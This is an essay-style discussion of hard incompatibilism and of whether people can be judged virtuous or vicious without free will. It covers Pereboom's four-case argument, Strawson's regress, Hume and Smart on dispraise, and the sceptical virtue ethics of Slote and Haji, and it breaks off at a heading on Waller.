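# Judging character without free will: hard incompatibilism, virtue and vice, blame and punishment

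## What hard incompatibilism denies and what it leaves open

Hard incompatibilism is the view that people lack the free will they would need to deserve blame or praise, whether or not determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. The leading defender of hard incompatibilism is the American philosopher Derk Pereboom, who argues for it in *Living without Free Will* (2001) and *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). Older sceptics about free will, including Spinoza and d'Holbach, were hard determinists. They thought determinism was true and concluded that nobody is responsible in the sense that deserved blame requires. Few people hold that view now, largely because many think quantum mechanics casts doubt on determinism, and most sceptics today defend some successor to it.

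Many hard incompatibilists still call one person generous and another cruel, and it is not obvious that they are entitled to. The question arises with Robert Alton Harris, whose case philosophers have argued over since Gary Watson wrote about it in 1987. In the summer of 1978, Harris and his brother kidnapped two teenagers, Michael Baker and John Mayeski, in San Diego County because they wanted a car for a bank robbery. Harris promised not to hurt them, then shot Mayeski in the back, chased Baker down and killed him as he cowered in a bush. Afterwards he laughed about it and ate a hamburger the boys had bought.

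Craig Agule, in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*, sets these facts beside Harris's childhood. Harris's father beat him with a bamboo cane, and would load a gun and tell him to run. When Harris was 14, his mother left with his siblings but without him. He spent most of his early teens in youth facilities and prisons, where he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself. A psychiatrist testified at his sentencing that he had antisocial personality disorder, probably as a result of this treatment. Agule warns that the record of Harris's mental state is patchy, but it is easy to believe that his childhood made him the man he became.

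"Callous" seems the right word for Harris. Yet Watson reported ambivalence about him, and Pete Wilson, the governor who refused him clemency, spoke of his compassion for "Robert Harris the child". Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, starts from the same discomfort and extends it to everyone. The causes of Harris's character are unusually easy to see, but other people's characters also come from forces they did not control. If that removes Harris's desert, it removes everybody's. The question is then what anyone may still say about him.

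### Basic desert

Pereboom denies that people are morally responsible in one specific sense. In the definition that Gregg Caruso, a fellow sceptic, quotes in his *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a person is responsible for an action when it belongs to her in a way that makes her deserve blame for knowingly doing wrong, or praise for knowingly doing something exemplary. The desert is *basic* because she deserves the blame or praise "just because she has performed the action", knowing its moral status. It does not depend on any good that blaming her would do, or on rules that people would agree to live by. By contrast, a driver who breaks a parking rule may deserve a fine in a weaker sense, because the rule keeps the street clear. If the rule had no use, he would not deserve the fine.

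The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) includes a test, proposed by Caruso and Stephen Morris, that isolates basic desert. In the test, an all-knowing judge in the afterlife can treat people better or worse according to what they did on earth, but nothing the judge does can deter, reform or protect anyone. If even a slight difference in treatment would still be appropriate, only basic desert could justify it. Sceptics think no difference would be appropriate.

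Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, uses a harsher example, writing that true responsibility is the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment. The example of the judge is a better guide to what sceptics deny, because someone who thinks hell a monstrous punishment for any finite wrong can still believe in basic desert. They might think that Harris deserves one bad night for what he did, whether or not it improves him.

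### The argument that nobody has it

Pereboom argues by elimination. If people had the free will that basic desert requires, it would either be compatible with determinism, as compatibilists think, or require determinism to be false, as libertarians about free will think. He tries to rule out both possibilities.

Derk Pereboom argues against compatibilists with a story in four versions, which differ only in what causes Professor Plum's decision. In each version, Plum decides to kill Ms White for his own advantage, and does. He also meets the conditions that leading compatibilists set for acting freely. Selfishness is in character for him, and the desire that moves him is not irresistible. He wants to have the desire he acts on, which is Harry Frankfurt's condition. His thinking responds to reasons, as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require, since he would have held back if he had expected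 much worse consequences for himself. He also has the general ability to govern his conduct by moral reasons, which is R. Jay Wallace's condition.

- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum begins to deliberate. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and the reasoning leads inevitably to the decision to kill. Without the button he would not have killed her.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life, so that in his present circumstances he reasons egoistically and decides to kill.
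- **Case 3.** There are no neuroscientists. The training practices of Plum's community shaped his reasoning in the same way, before he was able to resist them.
- **Case 4.** Plum had a normal upbringing in a universe where determinism is true, and the same reasoning leads to the same decision.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He argues that Plum is not responsible in Case 2 either, because it cannot matter whether the interference happened a few seconds or forty years earlier. Case 3 replaces the scientists with a community, and Pereboom finds nothing in this change that could restore responsibility. Harris's case is close to this one, though his training was crueller. In Case 4 nobody shaped Plum by design, but Pereboom thinks this makes no difference, because Plum would be no more responsible in Case 1 if the interference came from a machine that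 nobody had designed. In all four cases factors beyond Plum's control determine what he decides, and Pereboom takes this to be the best explanation of why Plum is never responsible.

Libertarians can accept all of this and reply that determinism is false. On the most popular libertarian theories, called event-causal, earlier events such as the agent's having certain beliefs and desires cause her decision, but only with some probability. Pereboom considers a decision in which moral motives favour one option, self-interest favours the other, and the two are equally strong. The earlier events then give each outcome a chance of about 50 per cent. Since these events are the only causes the theory allows, nothing about the agent settles which outcome occurs. He calls this the disappearing agent objection, and it is closely related to the older complaint that an undetermined choice is a matter of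 luck. Mark Balaguer has answered that such a "torn" decision is still the agent's own, because nothing further from outside tips the balance. But on this account nothing about her tips it either, so she still lacks the control Pereboom was asking for. Pereboom objects in a similar way to theories on which free decisions have no cause at all. He thinks their defenders either bring causation back under another name or leave the agent without control.

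A third kind of libertarian holds that the agent herself, as a substance rather than a bundle of events, causes her decisions without being determined to do so. Pereboom grants that this would supply the missing control, but objects that it does not fit the physics. If the laws are deterministic, an agent's free choices would make matter in her brain depart from the course the laws determine, unless her choices always happened to match that course, a coincidence "too wild to be credible". A similar problem arises if the laws are probabilistic. If a very large number of possible actions each have a physical component with a 32 per cent chance of occurring, the laws make it nearly certain that about 32 per cent of those components will occur. If free agents settle which ones occur, it would be astonishing for their choices to keep matching that percentage.

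This last step is empirical, and a reader who doubts that physical law governs everything in the brain can reject it. Strawson's argument does not depend on physics. He says that when people act for reasons, what they do follows from how they are, mentally speaking. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in some respects, and for that they must have consciously and successfully chosen to be that way. But to make such a choice, they must already have some principles of choice, P1. To be responsible for the result, they must be responsible for P1, and so must have chosen P1 in the light of earlier principles, P2, and so on without end. No one can complete an infinite series of choices, so no one is truly responsible.

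Strawson accepts that people change, but argues that whether someone tries to change, and how far he succeeds, depends on what heredity and experience have already made of him. Random events along the way cannot make him responsible for the result, since nobody is responsible for those events. A self that stood apart from his character and decided freely in the light of it would not make him responsible either, because its decisions would depend on how that self already was. Strawson concludes that punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for the natural colour of their hair.

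If the argument has a weak point, it is the step from responsibility for one's acts to responsibility for oneself. Michael McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, objects that a requirement of this kind merely expresses the incompatibilist's intuition and so cannot serve as an argument for it. Strawson admits that compatibilists can define responsibility without the requirement, but he denies that responsibility in their sense would make punishment ultimately just. He reports that only two students rejected the argument in fifteen years of teaching, which is good evidence that the idea comes naturally but little evidence that it is true.

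Compatibilists have put most of their effort into Plum, and McKenna sorts their replies into two kinds. Soft-liners agree that the manipulated Plum is not responsible but look for a relevant difference between him and an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Hard-liners accept that there is no such difference and deny that this sort of manipulation removes responsibility. McKenna takes the hard line because an incompatibilist can usually amend the story to remove whatever difference the soft-liner finds. Pereboom amended Case 1 in a similar way. In the 2001 version the neuroscientists produced Plum's every state moment by moment, and critics objected that such a Plum was hardly an agent. In the 2014 version they press a button once. McKenna prefers to start from Case 4, where Plum is a normal adult capable of remorse and pride, and where an open-minded person ought to be undecided about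 his responsibility. If the cases really are alike, that person should be undecided about Case 1 too. Pereboom answers that someone who is undecided and still inquiring should let Case 1 change her mind. Philosophers have not settled which end of the series to trust more, but one can ask what follows if the sceptics are right without resolving that dispute.

### Four kinds of judgment

People say several different sorts of thing about a man like Harris, and the sceptic's argument does not bear on all of them equally.

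| Kind of judgment | Said of Harris | Where hard incompatibilists stand |
|---|---|---|
| Axiological: something is good or bad | "It is terrible that those boys died." | They accept it. |
| Aretaic: a person has a virtue or a vice | "He was callous." | Many accept it; critics doubt that they can. |
| Deontic: an act is obligatory, permitted or wrong | "He ought not to have fired." | They disagree among themselves. |
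| Blame or praise: a person deserves a response for what he did | "He deserves to suffer for it." | They reject it by definition. |

Judgments about what is good or bad (axiological judgments) are the safest. A flood can be bad though no one is responsible for it, and Pereboom bases the rest of his ethics on judgments of this kind. He concedes that judgments about what people ought to do (deontic judgments) may be less secure. Saying that Harris ought not to have fired seems to imply that he could have refrained, which determinism puts in question.

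The last row needs a qualification, because "blame" has more than one meaning. The sceptic by definition rejects blame that a person basically deserves, and with it retributivism, the view that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it. Pereboom keeps a practice that he still calls blame, in which one asks the wrongdoer why he did it and whether he thinks it was right, in the hope that he will recognise a bad disposition in himself and try to get rid of it. Pereboom justifies this practice by the protection of possible victims, reconciliation and the wrongdoer's own moral improvement. So sceptics deny that anyone is to blame in the sense that the afterlife judge would need, but not in every sense.

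Aretaic judgments are the hard case. The *Moral Responsibility* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers the account of the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who thought that blaming someone had two parts: a negative assessment of the conduct, which he named "dispraise", and an ascription of responsibility for it. If the two can be separated, one can think badly of Harris without blaming him. Wallace objected that Smart had left out attitudes essential to blame, such as resentment. A sceptic can welcome this objection, because the more blame involves beyond a low opinion, the easier it should be to hold that opinion without blaming.

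### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is as ambiguous as "blame", and the usual way of distinguishing its senses comes from an exchange between Susan Wolf and Watson. Wolf criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their "real self", meaning roughly the values by which they govern their conduct. Her best-known example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to be a happy sadist like his father. His cruelty expresses exactly what he values, but Wolf thought it might still be unfair to hold him responsible for it, because his upbringing had left him unable to see that it was wrong. She concluded that real-self theories capture only a superficial kind of responsibility.

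Watson replied in his 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility" that she had confused two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person when it is her own, in that it shows what she is like and what she values. He denied that attributability is superficial, because knowing where someone stands on moral questions is central to ethical life. It is also the basis for what he called aretaic appraisal, the assessment of people's virtues and vices as shown in their thought and action. Accountability involves making demands of people and responding adversely when they fail to meet them, which raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. Neil Levy restates this in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* by saying that a person is accountable for an action if it is fair to sanction him for it. Harris's cruelty could therefore be fully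 attributable to him, and his childhood could still count against holding him accountable.

David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third sense. A person is answerable for an attitude or an act when others can fairly ask for the reasons behind it. To distinguish this from attributability, he describes a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her care shows what she is like, but she has no reasons to offer for it, so asking for them would be pointless. Angela Smith (2012), in a reply with the same main title, thinks the mother does have reasons, in the history she shares with her son. Smith holds that answerability is the only moral responsibility there is, and that to blame someone is always, at least implicitly, to demand a justification. A man is not responsible for his height, for example,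 because it makes no sense to demand that he justify it. On her view, accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others.

Fernando Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, argues that the most basic division in the field concerns the role of deserved harm. That fits the sceptics' position well, since by definition they reject accountability wherever the fairness of the sanction rests on basic desert. They need not reject every burden on wrongdoers, because some may have another justification, such as protecting others.

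Hard incompatibilists mostly keep answerability. Pereboom holds wrongdoers answerable by questioning them, and he justifies the questions by what asking them may achieve. This may not be the answerability Smith has in mind. If she is right that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, a sceptic who accepts it can no longer say simply that nobody is morally responsible. He has to say, as Pereboom does, that nobody is responsible in a way that involves desert.

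Most sceptics also think they can accept attributability, since they distinguish whether an act reflects a person's character from what he deserves for it. Harris's laughter showed what he was like, however he came to be that way. Attributionists object that attributability is enough for moral responsibility and blame, so a sceptic who attributes the cruelty to Harris has blamed him, whether she means to or not.

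## How a trait can be judged good or bad when nobody chose it

A sceptic who calls Harris callous without blaming him needs to explain what he means. Few people can think about Harris eating his murder victims' hamburgers without wanting him punished, so two nurses on a stroke ward make a better first example.

An old man who has lost most of his speech rings his bell for the fourth time in an hour. If Joan is on duty, she comes, waits while he searches for the word, and works out that he wants his glasses. If Brenda is on duty, she moves the bell out of his reach. Each behaves like this most days. When Joan was growing up, her parents looked after her sick grandmother at home for years without complaint. Brenda's family slapped children who cried, and she learned to ignore crying, including her own. Suppose these upbringings fully explain the difference between the two women.

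Most people would say that Joan is patient and Brenda is callous. To reach these judgments, they need a standard, evidence that each woman has a stable trait, and a reason to attribute the trait to her. They then measure the trait against the standard.

### The four steps

We can judge a nurse's traits as good or bad by what patients need. A man who cannot speak needs a nurse who will wait for him, whatever kind of childhood the nurse had.

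A person's history can give them grounds to object to criticism without changing the standard they are judged by. In *On an Apparent Asymmetry in Attitude Desert*, David Alm (2007) uses an example from the film *Taxi Driver*. Wizard, an older cab driver, gives his troubled young colleague Travis some rambling advice. Travis calls it about the dumbest thing he has ever heard, and Wizard asks whether he expected Bertrand Russell. Alm points out that Wizard does not really dispute that the advice was dumb. He objects to the implication that he could have done better with reasonable effort. Criticism usually carries that implication, because there is little point in criticising people who cannot improve. But the implication comes from the act of criticising, and the advice would be just as dumb if Travis had kept quiet. Brenda could make a similar objection by pointing to the house she grew up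 in. By her family's standard she may even be rather gentle, but she is callous by the ward's standard, which is the only one that matters to the man with the bell.

The second step is to decide whether an act is evidence of the trait. One bad night proves little, since Brenda might have been at the end of a double shift. A commenter on *Separate morality from free will*, a post by Phil Goetz on the forum LessWrong, imagines that Dr Evil makes people do terrible things with a mind-control ray, and that somebody then destroys the ray. The commenter argues that what the victims did under the ray has no bearing on whether they are good or bad people, because it does not help to predict what they will do next. But if someone acts badly because of the way the atoms in his brain are arranged, and they are still arranged that way, his act does count as evidence. The commenter is right that an act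 can fail to show what a person is like, but he goes too far in treating a judgment of character as simply a prediction, since people judge the dead as well.

The timing of the neuroscientists' interference may not affect Plum's responsibility for the killing, but it does affect what we can learn about him from it. The killing is a poor guide to how selfish he usually is if they press a button just before he deliberates, but a good one if they programmed him at the start of his life. The history of an act can therefore help to establish whether there is a stable trait behind it. This evidence does not depend on whether the person controlled that history, since Plum had no more control in the second case than in the first.

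A stable pattern may still not be attributable to the person in the relevant way. If Brenda missed the bell every night because she was going deaf, the cause would be her hearing, not her character. Angela Smith (2008), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, holds that people's attitudes, and even what they notice and neglect, generally reflect their judgments about what is important. Brenda hears the bell, knows what it means and does not think the man's trouble is worth the walk. Attributionists, as Levy describes them, think a lack of control matters only when it means that the act does not reflect where the person stands on questions of value. Brenda's indifference to the man is her own even though she never chose it.

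We judge a trait by comparing it with the standard. Alm notes that a low opinion of someone can be false in two ways: the person may lack the trait, or the trait may not justify the opinion. A stupid man who cannot help being stupid is still stupid, so a lack of control cannot make the opinion false in the first way. If control matters, it must be because an unchosen defect does not lower a person's value. That is a serious objection to concluding that Brenda is worth less than Joan. But calling Brenda callous may simply mean that she is indifferent to other people's distress and that this is a bad way to be.

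### Adding the question of control

None of the four steps required asking whether Joan and Brenda controlled what they became. In the story they did not, and this rules out some conclusions but not others.

| Conclusion | Given that neither woman controlled it |
|---|---|
| Joan is patient and Brenda is callous. | Stands |
| Brenda's indifference is bad for her patients. | Stands |
| The stroke ward should have Joan. | Stands |
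| Brenda will probably do the same next week. | Stands, though knowing where the habit came from may help someone to change it |
| Joan deserves credit for having become patient. | Falls |
| Brenda deserves a hard time, even if it helps nobody. | Falls |

Suppose instead that Brenda was gentle at twenty and hardened herself on purpose, because an older colleague told her that soft nurses do not last. Many people would now think worse of her, and a believer in free will might say that her callousness is her own fault. Strawson would reply that she took the advice because of what she was already like. Whoever is right, people now have a second thing to judge, her decision at twenty, but she is just as callous when the man rings as she was in the first version of the story.

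In *‘Ought’, ‘can’, free will and responsibility*, Smart (1984) imagines a mad scientist who rewires the brain of a happy and successful poet, turning him into an equally happy and successful engineer. The engineer later designs a bridge negligently, and it collapses and kills people. Smart thinks it is debatable how far common sense would hold him responsible. But hardly anyone would hesitate to call him negligent, and a town that wanted another bridge would be foolish to overlook his negligence because a scientist had rewired his brain.

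A trait like the engineer's negligence or Brenda's callousness is an *accidental property*. Here that means a trait that a person might have lacked and has through factors beyond her control. Traditionally, philosophers use the phrase for a property that a thing could lack and still be the same thing, such as the colour of a door. An accidental trait can still be important, deep and lasting, as Brenda's callousness may be. Someone's mother tongue is accidental in this sense, since she would have had a different one if she had been adopted at birth into another country, yet it affects almost everything she says.

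### Smart on praise and dispraise

Calling Brenda callous without blaming her is an example of what Smart called dispraise. In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961), he attacked the libertarian theory of free will and asked how people should change their habits of praise and blame if it is false. He noticed that "praise" has two opposites. One is blame, and the other is dispraise, such as calling someone unmathematical or a footballer incompetent. Praising a man for his mathematical talent does not imply blaming another man who cannot do algebra however hard he tries. Praise and dispraise in this sense grade a person as good or bad in some way, and he thought people could grade moral qualities exactly as they grade beauty or strength.

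Smart found blame harder to account for because it ascribes responsibility. As Alm explains, Smart thought that people usually have in mind a strong kind of responsibility, supposedly incompatible with determinism. He wanted to drop that and keep something more modest. On his proposal, as Smith sets it out, to blame someone is to dispraise him for something that dispraise can influence. It makes sense to blame a lazy boy for not doing his homework, because blame may get him to do it, but it makes no sense to blame a very stupid one. This distinction doesn't depend on how the boys came to be as they are, and the lazy boy may not have chosen his laziness any more than the other chose his stupidity.

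Smart's 1984 chapter separates blame from control just as sharply. A man carrying a charity's money hands it to a robber who threatens to shoot him. A secret agent, under the same threat, gives up the names of his colleagues, who will die as a result. Smart says the two are equally free, since each does what he most wants in the circumstances and would have acted otherwise if he had wanted to. Yet Smart would blame only the agent, because censuring him encourages other agents to hold out, while censuring a man for giving up a bag of money to save his life does no good.

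If a sharp word from the ward sister would make Brenda leave the bell alone, Smart would blame her, as he would the lazy boy. If nothing would make her leave it alone, he would not blame her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* raises an awkward consequence for utilitarian accounts like his: when someone responds badly to criticism, it may work better to flatter and cajole her, which weakens the case for blaming her. This is a real problem for a theory of blame but not for a theory of dispraise, because Brenda is equally callous whether or not anyone could gain by telling her so.

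### Hume on natural abilities

David Hume anticipated Smart's view in *Of natural abilities*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he attacked the customary division between moral virtues and abilities such as good sense and wit. He observed that both are qualities of mind and both win people love and esteem. Even a man with the best intentions wins little regard if he is a fool.

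Hume's opponents objected that abilities are involuntary and so have no merit. Hume replied, first, that many recognised virtues, such as constancy and fortitude, are also involuntary, and that people can hardly ever change their characters much. A bad temper is a greater vice the stronger it is, even though its owner is then less able to help it. Second, he asked why virtue and vice should not be involuntary, as beauty and deformity are. He thought that people call a quality virtuous or vicious because contemplating it pleases or pains them, and nobody supposes that a quality must be voluntary to please. Third, he denied that actions involve any more free will than qualities do. He granted that people act more voluntarily than they form beliefs, but held that being voluntary is not the same as being free.

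Hume also explained why anyone drew the line. Rewards and punishments can change the conduct that comes from moral qualities, but punishing a man for folly does little good. Legislators and clergymen therefore concentrated on what they could influence and gave it a special name. Smart made the same contrast over two hundred years later with the lazy boy and the stupid one. In a later appendix, *Of some Verbal Disputes*, Hume attributed the distinction more to theology. Divines treated morality as if it were civil law, with rewards and punishments attached, and so had to make everything depend on whether an act was voluntary. The ancient moralists had cared much less about this. Hume lists patience, Joan's trait, among the virtues that depend "little or not at all on our choice".

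Robin Attfield (1971), in *Talents, Abilities and Virtues*, thinks that all three replies fail. Against the first, he says that people ordinarily suppose that a man's past choices partly formed his character, and that Hume would need a reason to think otherwise. Against the third, he says that an opponent can give up free will and still insist that virtues be voluntary. He is surely right that choices help to form character. Joan, for example, may have counted to ten many times in her first year on the ward. Strawson's regress is compatible with this, and shows at most that she was not ultimately responsible for being someone who would bother to count.

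Attfield raises a deeper objection to the second reply. He says that not all praise is moral praise, and that if people treated every defect as a vice, they could justly berate others for nervousness, ignorance or an uncultivated upbringing. In his view, some defects call for indignation and others for regret or pity. He accuses Hume of proposing a reform under which "the underprivileged could legitimately be censured". Hard incompatibilists who adopt Hume's view avoid this damaging result because they deny that having a vice, whether callousness or nervousness, makes it just to berate someone. But Attfield is right that people respond differently to cruelty and to dullness, and a sceptic about free will must explain the difference without relying on control.

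### Looks, wit, temper and kindness

Kindness is not the only one of these qualities that people can influence, so control may not explain the difference between kindness and the rest. People can improve their looks somewhat by exercising and washing, and Hume was willing to count cleanliness as a virtue. Schooling sharpens intelligence. Temperament usually shows early and changes slowly. Kindness may respond to practice more than any of these, but that is a difference of degree, and how much people are disposed to practice depends partly on their upbringing.

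Aristotle made the best-known attempt to find a sharper difference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought we can blame a vicious man even if he can no longer choose well, because he could once have chosen not to become vicious. The encyclopedia calls this neat but unconvincing, because Aristotle himself put so much weight on upbringing. Many vices form in childhood, before people can deliberate properly. Brenda, for example, learned not to care about people who cry before she could ask herself whether she should. Some vices also damage the ability to deliberate.

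Hume observed that people hardly praise a good memory, unless it is astonishing, but care a great deal about good judgment. This counts against explaining the difference by choice, since judgment is no more voluntary than memory. It is also hard to say in the abstract why memory should have less merit. Hume's explanation is that most people's memories serve them about equally well in daily life, while small differences in judgment have consequences.

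Kindness stands out on the same test because Joan's patience does the old man good every time he rings. Intelligence can serve almost any purpose, and more of it would only help Brenda hide the bell better. Kindness also differs from looks and intelligence because it consists partly in how much other people matter to someone. A plain or slow nurse can care deeply about her patients, but a callous one cannot. Temperament falls somewhere in between, since an irritable nurse may care a good deal about the man whose bell irritates her. So people have a reason to single out kindness and callousness even if they no more choose these traits than they choose their noses. The later philosophers Michael Slote and Bruce Waller accept virtue and vice without moral responsibility on broadly these lines.

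### Apples and racehorses

If calling Brenda callous is like grading apples or racehorses, the judgment seems to leave out the fact that she is a person. Wolf made a similar complaint, saying that earthquakes and defective tyres can also have good or bad qualities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that on the utilitarian account people seem to deserve criticism only as a cracked mug does. Smith remembers a school doctor who put her below average on the height chart every year and once found that she had failed his hearing test. Neither result gave anyone grounds to reproach her. She thinks that calling someone cruel must involve more than this, because to criticize someone morally is to demand an answer from them.

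Smart conceded that most people do not praise and blame dispassionately, but he thought that they should, and that blame ought to be "just as dispassionate as dispraise of a woman's nose". This view is consistent but hard to live up to. As Smith remarks, Smart himself was rather indignant about the "pharisees" who go on judging others.

Hume has the better answer, because he recognised that approval can feel different in different cases, even among the virtues. Caesar and Cato were both virtuous, he wrote, but people love Caesar and esteem Cato, and would like to have Caesar for a friend and to be Cato themselves. In a passage that Attfield quotes, Hume also said that a convenient house and a virtuous character produce different feelings, although people approve of both for their usefulness. Attfield complains that Hume left the variation unexplained, but it can be explained without bringing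 in control. Brenda has an attitude towards the man with the bell, and "callous" is a judgment of that attitude, whereas an apple has no attitude towards the person who eats it. The man has reason to mind Brenda's attitude in a way that nobody has reason to mind a bruise on an apple, and he would still have that reason if he knew all about her childhood.

A judgment can hurt without accusing anyone of a fault. The word would hurt Brenda, whereas a grade cannot hurt an apple, but that does not make the word an accusation. Smith was "deeply mortified" to fail the hearing test, though she could not have helped it. Hume thought that memories of one's own stupidity haunt a person much as memories of bad conduct do.

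## Sceptics who keep virtue and vice

Hume thought that people are responsible for what they do, and Smart redefined blame instead of giving it up, so neither had to rely on virtue and vice alone. Other philosophers have tried to do so, denying that anyone deserves blame while still calling people vicious. They disagree about what else we must give up.

These sceptics are easier to compare if they all judge the same man. The philosopher Ted Honderich, in a passage that Doyle (2013) quotes in *Extract 9*, mentions a vicious husband and father who can see a divorce coming. Suppose that he quietly empties the family's savings account, and his wife finds out when the rent goes unpaid. He is sane, nobody forced him, and he does not much care how his children will manage. Suppose also that he learned to treat people this way from his father, and that his upbringing fully explains his behaviour.

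### Spinoza and Nietzsche

Spinoza thought that people believe they are free because they know what they want but not what makes them want it. His *Ethics* (1677) is still a book about how to live, a combination that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza* describes as seemingly paradoxical. He distinguished free will, which he thought an illusion, from freedom, which he thought people could achieve. He suggested that we form a model of human nature and call people more or less perfect depending on how close they come to it. The model is a standard for judging people in general, as the ward's standard was for judging the two nurses.

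Henry Oldenburg, who corresponded with Spinoza for years, objected that people who do wrong by the necessity of their natures have an excuse. Spinoza agreed. In a letter of 1676 he wrote that a horse has an excuse for being a horse and not a man, but it is still a horse. A man who goes mad from a dog's bite also has an excuse, yet others are right to kill him. Someone who cannot govern his desires may plead weakness, but he will never have peace of mind. Spinoza added no punishment to this, because he thought such a person was worse off simply for being as he is. He also thought indignation was bad and repentance was not a virtue, so he gave up more of ordinary morality than most modern sceptics want to.

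The virtue ethicist Michael Slote (2012), in *Moral Responsibility without Free Will*, names Spinoza's *Ethics* as the familiar source of the idea that we can judge people morally even though they are not free. Vilhauer (2008), in *Hard Determinism, Humeanism, and Virtue Ethics*, credits Spinoza with the first virtue ethics for hard determinists, but notes that it is egoistic in a way that Slote's is not. Spinoza would fault the husband first for letting greed get the better of him, whereas most people would start with what he did to his wife and children.

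Friedrich Nietzsche attacked the idea of responsibility more harshly. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) he compared the idea of causing oneself to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889) he accused theologians of inventing free will so that they could find people guilty. Yet he readily ranked people as noble or base, healthy or sick. *Human, All Too Human* (1878) offers a way to do both. Just as we can love a plant or a work of art without crediting it with merit, Nietzsche recommended admiring the strength and beauty of human actions without finding merit in them. He was not consistent about this. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) he wrote admiringly of a "sovereign individual" who is proud of being responsible, though scholars still argue about how seriously he meant it. His work also shows that scepticism about desert does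 not necessarily make people gentle, since someone can despise whole classes of people while believing that none of them could help being as they are.

### Slote on the deplorable and the blameworthy

Slote's "Ethics Without Free Will" (1990) is the paper that modern sceptics usually cite. As Haji (2002) reports in *Virtue Ethics without Metaphysical Freedom*, Slote begins by remarking that philosophers have long thought free will important because they assume that moral responsibility and ethics both depend on it. He argues that virtue ethics, which starts from what people are like rather than from rules about what they must do, does not depend on free will.

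His main argument is that people can have a vice without being to blame for it. Vilhauer, who uses a similar case, thinks it plainly a mistake to blame someone whose cruelty comes from childhood abuse. But that person must still be cruel, or there would be nothing to excuse. If determinism is true, every vice has a history that rules out blame just as firmly, though people still have their vices. Vilhauer's own example is Doug, who steals because thieves brought him up. Hard determinists can call Doug thievish, warn other people about him and watch their wallets. They can also tell him what theft does to its victims, in the hope that he will change. But they cannot say that he deserves to suffer because he stole.

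Slote built a larger theory on this distinction in *From Morality to Virtue* (1992), which Athanassoulis examines in *Common-Sense Virtue Ethics and Moral Luck*. Slote proposed replacing specifically moral terms of assessment with "admirable" and "deplorable", which apply to talents and achievements as well as to conduct. He thought these words had no essential connection with blame. A psychotic killer's condition is a "terrible way to be", but if he cannot help it, he is deplorable without being blameworthy, much as a dog can be vicious without being blameworthy. Slote's other example is a man who cannot find work during the Depression. If being a good father partly means providing for one's family, this man falls short as a father, though nobody could blame him.

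The second example was a mistake. Stephen Darwall doubted that many people think less of a father like that. Athanassoulis compares him with a captain in Aristotle who throws his cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship. The loss is regrettable, but he may still be an excellent captain, and a father who looks for work every day and finds none may be an excellent father. She and Darwall are both right about the case, but Darwall is wrong to conclude from it that what we deplore depends at least sometimes on what was within a person's control. Neither the father nor the killer controlled his situation, so control cannot be what separates them. A simpler explanation is that the killer's viciousness is a fact about him, while the father's unemployment is a fact about the labour market and doesn't show how much he cares for his children.

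Athanassoulis has a better objection to Slote's view. If it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control, it looks equally unfair to call them deplorable for it. Slote replies that people admire a gift for music even though they accept that it is partly luck, and he asks why moral character should be different. Like Hume's comparison with beauty, this works well as a defence of the judgment's truth. It works less well as a defence of the word "deplorable", which is a harsher thing to say to someone than that he sings flat.

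Athanassoulis also objects that Slote has no room for blaming a grossly negligent builder whose carelessness kills someone. This will not trouble a hard incompatibilist, who already believes that the builder does not deserve blame. The same goes for her example of Myra Hindley, who helped Ian Brady to murder children in the 1960s and later claimed that she would have led a normal life if she had never met him. Athanassoulis thinks Slote leaves this kind of luck, luck in who one becomes, unsolved. A sceptic can grant that Hindley's claim may be true and still point out that, having met Brady, she took part in murdering children.

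Slote gave up his scepticism about responsibility. In the 2012 chapter, he argues that justice, properly understood, also allows judgments of responsibility and accountability, even without free will. Hard incompatibilists can accept this only if the accountability involves no basic desert.

### Haji's examination

In a chapter of *Deontic Morality and Control* (2002), Haji questions whether Slote's virtue ethics is as compatible with determinism as Slote believes. He then considers a version sketched by Watson, in which one first works out what traits a person needs to live well as a human being and then judges actions by those traits. Haji thinks this version does seem compatible with determinism, but he objects to its account of wrong action. On Watson's theory, calling an action wrong means that it goes against the virtues, whereas in ordinary speech it means that the person was obliged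 not to do it. Haji holds that nobody has such obligations in a deterministic world. He calls facts about what is right, wrong and obligatory "deontic anchors", and argues that virtue ethics cannot make up for losing them.

This objection succeeds against anyone who offers virtue ethics as a complete replacement for morality. Someone who can say only that it was callous to empty the account cannot say that the husband had a duty to leave it alone, and that is a loss. But the objection gives no reason to stop calling the act callous. Haji ends the chapter by arguing that judgments of obligation are distinct from judgments of praise and blame, and from judgments about what is good. If he is right, a sceptic who gives up one kind of judgment need not give up the others, which is very much what Slote wanted.

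In *Morals from Motives* (2001), Slote defined wrong actions as those that come from bad motives. *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011) argues that, when he deals with luck, he assumes that wrong actions are also blameworthy. A sceptic who accepted both the definition and the assumption would have to call an action blameworthy whenever she called it wrong. The article suggests that a theory like Slote's might do better to drop "right" and "wrong" altogether. Vilhauer takes a similar approach and bases moral reasons on the desire to be virtuous.

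### Waller's distinction between having a fault and being at fault

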